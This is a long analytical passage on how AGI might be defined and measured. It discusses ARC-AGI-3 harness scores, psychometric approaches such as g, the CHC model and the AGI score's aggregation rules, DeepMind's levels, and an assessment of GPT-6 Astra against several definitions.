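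The ability therefore belongs to the model together with a working memory, and the standard harness removes most of that memory. A detective who forgets everything each night and has only a notebook to go by in the morning may solve fewer cases than her colleagues because she is worse at writing notes, even if she is just as good at detection. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their previous moves, so the adapter gives a better comparison with people. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the standard harness on those grounds in July. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but still expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

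Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that does more than preserve memory. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, older Claude models scored 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. Nobody had retrained the models, but the researchers had given them a method for working out an unknown game, which is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. In Chollet's view, then, some of the intelligence behind those scores came from the researchers.

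Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these figures from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with its reasoning kept. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter and Fable 5.2 is well ahead without it. The games evidently require something that the grid puzzles don't, because some models on the list do well on the older puzzles but can barely play the games. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

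### What the scores leave out

Astra was more efficient than people by the test's own measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize finds that the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game operates. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, and finds that they still are when compared with brute-force methods.

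But actions in a game are only part of Chollet's denominator. The score doesn't account for what a system learned before the game began, and large language models have trained on far more text than any child hears. Much of that text won't help with coloured grids, but some of it concerns programming, puzzles and video games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use this kind of test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. By that rule, Astra and the human testers weren't comparable. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can master unfamiliar games quickly, but it doesn't measure how efficiently Astra acquired that ability.

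An experiment with a very small model shows how much the missing part can matter. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained the model from scratch in an hour and a half on nothing but ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, higher than many large language models. If we look only at grid puzzles, the formula would rate it far above a chatbot with the same score. But the chatbot can also write letters, which the small model can't do, so the ranking would probably change if the scope included more kinds of tasks.

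### Whether ARC-AGI could ever show that AGI has arrived

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra got one. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was delighted that Astra built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for years, but he says it is unknown how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

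ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. One objection is that if the organisers replace every test that AI passes, no result could ever count as evidence of AGI, and nobody could use the definition to tell whether AGI exists.

Chollet's argument gives part of the answer. Once a test is famous, developers can prepare for it, and high scores start to reflect skill gained through preparation rather than the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In 2026, 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries in the two ARC competitions. Schools face much the same problem with preparation, so they write new exams every year, but on the same subject and at about the same level. ARC Prize went from puzzles to games and is now moving on to invention. New questions of the old kind would have dealt with preparation, so changing the kind of test needs a different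 justification.

ARC Prize says that its series of tests measures the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, so it looks for tasks that people can do easily and AI can't. If the organisers tried hard for several years and found no such task, that would be good evidence that the gap had closed. A claim of AGI can therefore be confirmed under ARC Prize's definition, but only slowly, and a single test can refute the claim much more easily than establish it. In early 2026, a score of 0.5% on games that ordinary people could play was enough to show that the models of the time did not meet the definition.

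The defence works only as long as ordinary people can pass the tests. They could solve the puzzles and play the games, but it is less clear that most people can produce new ideas on demand. A version of ARC-AGI-4 that most people failed would no longer measure a gap between them and AI.

### Learning after training

Another objection to calling any current model an AGI, whatever its score, is that using a model doesn't change the internal numbers set during training. Astra can work out a game in an afternoon, but unless something has stored its notes, it will have to work the game out again the next day.

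Chollet's terms seem to support the objection. He distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen record of what it has learned. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is the procedure that generates and trains a neural network for games, and the finished network is the skill program. He says that intelligence belongs to the process, not its product. On a literal reading, any intelligence is in OpenAI's training procedure, and Astra is only the result. Wang's definition also seems to support the objection, since a system that no longer changes has stopped adapting.

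The literal reading is hard to maintain after ARC-AGI-3. Astra was given games it had not seen, formed ideas about the rules, tested them and ended up playing more efficiently than most people. If a person did this, we would call it learning, wherever in the brain it took place. In one experiment, Astra could also write and run its own code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. Chollet's framework allows for this, because a skill program can have a working memory and some ability to adapt within its task.

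Stored files can extend such learning beyond what a model can hold in its context at one time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without any training on the test games. The system kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and the scripts it might need again. The model itself did not change, but the files gave the system more information to work with after an hour than it had at the start.

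The dispute is largely about whether notes can substitute for changes in the brain. For some skills they plainly can, since a new employee who writes down where the forms are kept doesn't need to remember it. But no set of instructions lets a beginner play the violin like someone who has practised for ten years. Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it chose to write and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning, which suggests that notes still lose a good deal even within a single game. Fable 5.2's 81.2% with the standard harness suggests that the loss is shrinking.

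Neither side can settle the matter with ARC-AGI-3, because it scores each game separately and gives no credit for applying what a system learned in earlier games. Chollet's formula has the same limit. For simplicity, it assumes that a system starts every task afresh, though he notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning. A suitable test would give a system a job for several months and compare its progress with that of a person hired on the same day.

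## Definitions that compare AI with human test scores

Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how people differ in mental ability, and several groups of AI researchers have borrowed their methods to define AGI. These methods appeal to researchers because they can give an AI the kinds of tests that people take without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But psychologists designed those tests to compare people, and the results can mean something different for a machine.

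### General intelligence in psychology

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this with correlations, which are 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Suppose a large group of adults takes four tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Remembering digits |
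|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Remembering digits | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for such a table. Here one factor is enough. Each test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.7 for shape puzzles and 0.5 for digits. Multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them, so vocabulary and arithmetic have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Real results never fit this neatly, but a single factor usually accounts for a large part of them. Psychologists call this factor the general factor, or g.

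Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. In the example, this share is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for digits, and 47% on average across the four tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40–60% as the typical range for people.

g describes how people differ, not the set of abilities inside one person or a part of the brain. If everyone on an island got the same scores on all four tests, there would be no differences for a factor to explain, and so no g, even though the islanders could still read, count and solve puzzles as well as anyone else.

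The "general" in g therefore means that people's scores on one test help to predict their scores on another, while in AGI it means that one system can do many kinds of tasks. A single AI model can be general in the second sense, but it can't have a g of its own, because g describes how test scores are related across a group.

The correlations also don't show why abilities go together. A good memory may help with mental arithmetic, or something like health or schooling may improve both.

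### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Scores on some tests are more closely correlated than g alone would predict. For example, vocabulary scores tend to correlate especially strongly with general knowledge scores, as do scores for mazes with scores for rotating shapes in the mind. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, organises abilities into three layers. The top layer is g, the middle layer has broad abilities such as visual processing, short-term memory and reasoning about new problems, and the bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated things. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination.

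A lot of evidence supports the model, and most major intelligence tests that psychologists give one-on-one now follow it at least loosely. But it comes from studying differences between people. An ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree would hardly show up in a factor analysis, because the scores would barely vary. That matters little when comparing people, but a machine could lack those very abilities.

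### Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn the CHC model into a definition. Kevin McGrew, a leading researcher on the CHC model, and the AI critic Gary Marcus are among the co-authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. It leaves out physical skills and scores ten mental abilities, each worth 10 percentage points, so a total of 100% means AGI.

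| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out the probability of a result with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
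| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press through simple tasks as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hardly any adult would get the glass bottle question wrong, so it partly makes up for the gap in the CHC model. Other tasks, such as calculus and a question about the role of Iran's Guardian Council, are harder than the label "well-educated adult" suggests.

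Each ability has several parts with their own weights. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse, so an AI that couldn't plan at all could score 99%. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points. To test this, a grader might ask about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero of the four points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would also be reasonable.

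The definition is a set of task descriptions with examples. Anyone can grade an AI by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on particular questions, and graders can reword questions to check for this. But two careful graders may reach different totals, so the 57% score is less exact than it looks.

The 57% score is also hard to interpret in human terms. An ordinary intelligence test compares a person with a norm sample, a group of people who have already taken it (for a child, usually others of the same age). Someone who does better than half of the sample is at the 50th percentile, regardless of the share of questions they got right. The AGI score is instead a share of the available points. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas,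 which is more than a college degree requires. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or on keeping a musical beat, so a typical well-educated adult might not count as a general intelligence on this test.

Researchers disagree about how good the human comparison is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. The second view seems right. Naming a group is a good start, but we also need to know how its members score.

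*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds one ambiguity in the definition, which doesn't specify whether an AI only has to do each task when asked. People at work often have to notice that a task needs doing, and a test made of separate requests won't measure whether an AI can do that.

### Whether borrowed memory counts

The most striking result in the table is GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. The model could use the current conversation but didn't learn from it, so a user would have to explain the same preferences again the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of "amnesia".

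Developers can work around a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long conversation to read or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions". Long contexts take a lot of computing power, and the researchers doubt that such contexts will be enough for work that builds up over weeks. They would prefer a memory that changes the model itself as the model gains experience.

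Their own tasks don't always require one. One example is to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation, which a chatbot that saves notes could do easily. Whether it gets the points depends on whether the grader is testing the model or the whole product. The same dispute arose over Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3, and here it can affect up to ten points.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it. Tools can also change what a test measures. If an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test measures search skill rather than memory. They suggest giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

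GPT-5's score is a poor guide to newer models. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which the test measures with a card-sorting task. The test-taker must work out the sorting rule after being told only whether each choice was right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 requires a similar kind of discovery, and GPT-6 Astra is very good at it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year when they published the definition in October 2025.

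### How one zero affects the total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide a crippling weakness. They give the example of an AI that would score 90% with full marks for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Another option is to change the aggregation rule. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, is stricter still about low scores. Here is what happens when nine abilities are at 100% and the tenth varies:

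| Weakest ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

None of these rules is right for every purpose. A person with severe amnesia may still read, reason and hold a conversation as well as ever, so a score of zero seems absurd. But she would struggle in most jobs, so an employer would probably think 90% too high. The geometric mean also rises from zero to 63% when the score for the weakest ability rises from zero to slightly above it, which is hard to justify for any purpose.

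Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to avoid choosing a single rule. He uses a formula that includes all three kinds of average:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of abilities and $s_i$ is the score for one of them. The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati calculates the overall score for values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. With this method, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%.

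A single zero would make the score zero for half of those values, so he replaces each zero with about a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%, and a billionth about 8%. The 24% depends much less on this choice because it also includes kinds of average that low scores reduce less.

Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage rose from zero to 30% and its other scores stayed the same. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A developer could therefore raise the ordinary average by improving almost any ability, but would have to improve memory to raise the geometric mean.

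He offers two arguments for a strict rule. The first is that human abilities depend on each other, so a mind that lacks one of them can't be general. That is plausible for some abilities, but the correlations between people's test scores don't prove it, since health or schooling could also produce them. The second is that his scores are close to the models' results on hard benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the makers chose to make the benchmark and need not match a percentage on a different test.

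Another problem with strict rules is that the result depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, even though it got zero for one part of it, adaptation. When Fourati takes an unweighted geometric mean of the parts, the score falls to 5%. A long list of narrow abilities is much more likely to contain a zero than a short list of broad ones, so the same AI will tend to score lower on the longer list.

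Other proposals replace the average with a minimum. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as memory and tool use, and takes an AI's worst result in each. To reach a level, the AI has to pass a threshold in every family. The level labeled "AGI" also requires the AI to keep improving itself without help, which few people would consider part of being a well-educated adult.

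*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from the CHC model but gives half of the total score to sensory and motor abilities. A chatbot with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50%, but it could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Hendrycks and colleagues set a single threshold for AGI, a score of 100%. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled adult, or somewhat better. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

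Morris and colleagues pair each of these labels with the word "narrow" or "general". In 2023, they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They rated ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. It was already competent at short essays and simple programs, but a general system's level depends on how well it does most tasks, and ChatGPT was still weak at many, including mathematics and getting facts right.

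The word "skilled" makes a large difference. Suppose that 100 adults in a village of 1,000 play chess, and a program beats 50 of the players and all 900 non-players. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th percentile of all adults. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison with skilled adults because employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than people chosen at random.

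But the comparison group then changes from task to task. A competent AGI would have to write as well as a typical skilled writer, program as well as a typical programmer and translate as well as a typical translator. Very few people could do all of that, so even the second of the five levels is well beyond what an ordinary person can do.

Morris and colleagues expected that an AGI would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at its level, though probably not 100%, because people have gaps too. They did not choose a number. They suggested rejecting a claim of AGI by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system that passes most of a broad test, including new tasks that the testers keep adding, can count as general for practical purposes.

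"Levels of AGI" rates a system by what it is capable of, which can be better than what its users get. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 at the expert level because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but says it might only be competent in practice, since many users didn't know how to describe what they wanted.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to using only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. A system that can do a dozen unrelated jobs isn't narrow in the way AlphaFold is, but it may be far from general. They propose five grades based on how many areas a system has mastered, one of which requires success in most human cognitive areas.

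OpenAI's five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, describe kinds of use, without a percentile or a group of people to compare the AI with. The stages are chatbots, reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators that can help with invention, and finally AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

They also assume that these abilities arrive in order. GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result about prime numbers, which arguably makes it an innovator. Yet when Epoch AI tested it on the organisation's own work, it made basic mistakes that a reliable agent would have avoided. DeepMind's levels fit this better, because a system can be at different levels on different tasks. Morris and colleagues also rate autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. An owner may still choose to use a very capable AI as a tool.

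### Profiles in place of one score

Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, developed DeepMind's approach further in March 2026. They list ten mental faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as recognising that one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting distractions. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

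This list gives some abilities much more prominence than Hendrycks and colleagues did. Planning is worth one point out of 100 in their score, but here it is a main part of one faculty.

Burnell and colleagues want to test each faculty with several private tasks, which an independent organisation would check. A large sample of people, representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school, would do the same tasks under the same conditions. By contrast, the 2023 levels compare AI with specialists, and the AGI score compares it with a highly proficient adult. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles, each with an estimate of its uncertainty, because AI models can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

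The paper doesn't combine the ten percentiles or say which profile would count as AGI, but it discusses what some profiles would mean. An AI below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median in all ten would match at least half of the people in the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone.

The middle description understates the achievement, because people who are above the median in one faculty aren't always above it in the others. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten, and if they were perfectly correlated, half would be. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, one person in 11 would be. An AI that was just above the median in all ten would therefore have a broader set of abilities than most people.

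When Burnell and colleagues published their framework, nobody could have drawn up a full profile. They considered the existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were also public, so models might have seen the answers.

Researchers can also measure how uneven a profile is. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) first calculate how many standard deviations an AI is above or below the human average on each task. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) They cap each result at 3 in either direction so that one extreme score doesn't dominate the index. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results, so it is zero for an AI that has the same result on every task.

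In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. Its profile was smoother because it improved more on the weaker task.

This example illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to describe a model. How jagged a model looks also depends on whom we compare it with. The example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with strong mathematics students on one task and with ordinary people on the other. Few adults could solve many of the competition's problems, so against the general public Gemini would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and its index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0.

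### General factors across AI models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI models, treating each model as psychologists would treat a person. The largest of these studies is by Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* report similar analyses. All three find that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that a single factor explains most of the differences:

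| Study | Models | Tests | Differences that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) finds the same pattern in Danish, where one component explains 75% of the differences across eight kinds of task. These figures are all higher than the 40–60% typical for people.

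The 90% figure deserves the least weight because it comes from only 19 models and five tests. The same study reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, so a model's score on one test doesn't always predict its score on another. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Still, the pattern in the larger samples is strong enough to need an explanation.

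Model size is an obvious candidate explanation for the general factor. If we tested children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all correlate because all three increase with age, and this would not be evidence of a general ability. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages, but studies of AI usually mix small models with very large ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension factor from 2023 had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the internal values set during training. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data with more computing power, so it is hard to tell which of these matters most. A better test would compare models of about the same size and training cost to see how much of the general factor remained.

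Shared training data could have a similar effect. Many models learn from much the same websites and books, and some are modified copies of the same original model, so a sample of 591 models may contain far fewer independent cases than a sample of 591 people. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether their factor indicates general intelligence or achievement. A student who has read the whole library will do well in most exams, but her results won't show how quickly she could learn something that isn't in the books.

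The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its own 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. For example, ten school exams would produce a stronger general factor than a mixture of exams, music and navigation.

Even a genuine general factor wouldn't show that any of the models was an AGI, because it would describe only how the models differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study scored zero for it, those scores wouldn't vary and would drop out of the analysis. One factor could then explain 90% of the remaining variation, even though every model lacked long-term memory storage.

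## One AI model judged by several definitions

Brockman and Huang both connected GPT-6 Astra with the arrival of AGI, so it is a good model for testing the definitions. On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared its published results with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI and noted that nobody had run some of the proposed tests directly on Astra.

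The table below starts from that comparison and adds the main definitions of AGI and some later results. Its last row comes from a bet between Marcus and Brundage about ten difficult tasks.

| Definition or test | Evidence about Astra | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone | One model drafts tax returns, builds 3D games and lays out circuit boards | Yes | Doing some tasks badly doesn't matter |
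| OpenAI's charter | 65% on Epoch AI's own work, 72.6% on a test of computer use | Not shown | Whether physical work counts, and whether doing tasks is enough to do a job |
| High-level machine intelligence | It has no body | No | Physical tasks count |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Nobody can calculate the score | None | The reference machine, and a threshold that nobody has set |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown | Whether small games can stand in for other skills, and whether training data counts as experience |
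| The AGI score | No known score (GPT-5 got 57%) | Untested | Whether saved notes count as long-term memory |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | 97.6% on very hard mathematics, but below an employee's standard at Epoch | Undecided | Which tasks count, and how many it has to pass |
| The Turing test | No known trial, but an older GPT model passed | Untested | Whether Astra can do what older models did |
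| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No known trial | Untested | Whether an AGI needs a body |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No confirmed successes | Not shown | Whether prize-winning work is part of general intelligence |

The least demanding definition is the only one the model is known to meet. For most of the others, there is no verdict because either nobody has run the test or nobody has decided what would count as passing.

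Epoch's October result is the most useful addition to the AGI Society's comparison. The Society had to rely largely on scores that OpenAI reported, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. We can't tell from these percentages whether Astra outperforms people unless people have taken the same tests. Epoch graded Astra by the standard it expects of its own staff, which is much closer to what the charter is about.

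Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is its best evidence of generality, but the benchmark covers only part of general intelligence. In the Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says the benchmark measures fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and efficient adaptation, but leaves out many aspects of human intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. That may be true of some tests, but it poorly explains the 99.9% score, because the adapter gave Astra only its own earlier reasoning.

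For the Turing test, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Astra could presumably do as well, though nobody seems to have checked. The Society also relied on earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain through its design. This was hard when programmers wrote every rule by hand. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at its answers, so passing the test may now depend more on the designers' ignorance than on the machine's creativity.

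### What Astra did and what other models did

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It concerns whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof. Astra then helped to formalise and verify it by putting it into a language in which a computer can check every step.

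The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several AI systems aren't necessarily abilities of Astra. Unreleased models were also behind many of the other proofs of famous conjectures in 2026, so those proofs are evidence of what AI companies can build but not of what Astra can do. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does credit Astra with helping to solve long-open mathematical problems, but "helping" could mean anything from checking a calculation to finding the main idea.

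The claim that OpenAI has built an AGI could be true because of the internal model, even if Astra isn't an AGI. Brockman's words, "For me personally, I do think we're there", could mean either that OpenAI has built an AGI or that Astra is one. Outsiders can test only the models they can use, so for now the claim about Astra is easier to check.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of the "G" in AGI.

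| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write brief biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
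| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

They left out physical tasks, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. Ten completely separate systems can't jointly win the bet, but developers may adapt a system to each task using a reasonable amount of resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible on those terms, so a task can count even if no system has actually done it.

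The threshold of eight is very high, because an AI that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the four hardest, which hardly any person could manage. The "ordinary" tasks aren't all easy either, since a later clarification requires the biographies and obituaries to match the quality of New York Times obituaries. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a good reason not to treat failure as proof that a system isn't an AGI, but it is a weaker objection to the bet itself, in which only success counts as evidence.

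On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He did not report how Astra performed on them. He complained that sceptics had not had early access to the model and asked whether it could make progress on the list.

It probably can. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to the video game task, although "almost any new video game" covers far more than small puzzles on a coloured grid. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but that task requires an AI to convert all 20 proofs in a sample from different areas of mathematics.

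Marcus's earlier lists also went out of date quickly. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, GPT-3 could solve most of the problems he had used to show GPT-2's weaknesses, and GPT-4 could solve most of the 15 he then set for GPT-3. So a count of zero in September 2026 may change before the judges meet.

### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived long before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, argued this in a 2023 essay, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They wrote that the best models of the time could "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for", and compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was feeble by later standards, but it counts as general-purpose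 because it could do many kinds of calculation.

Agüera y Arcas has since suggested to Musser that language models in particular have such broad abilities because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider ability. A person who loses the ability to understand or speak words after brain damage may still play chess and do mathematics. But in a language model, Agüera y Arcas argues, language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated, and the model can use other programs where it is weak.

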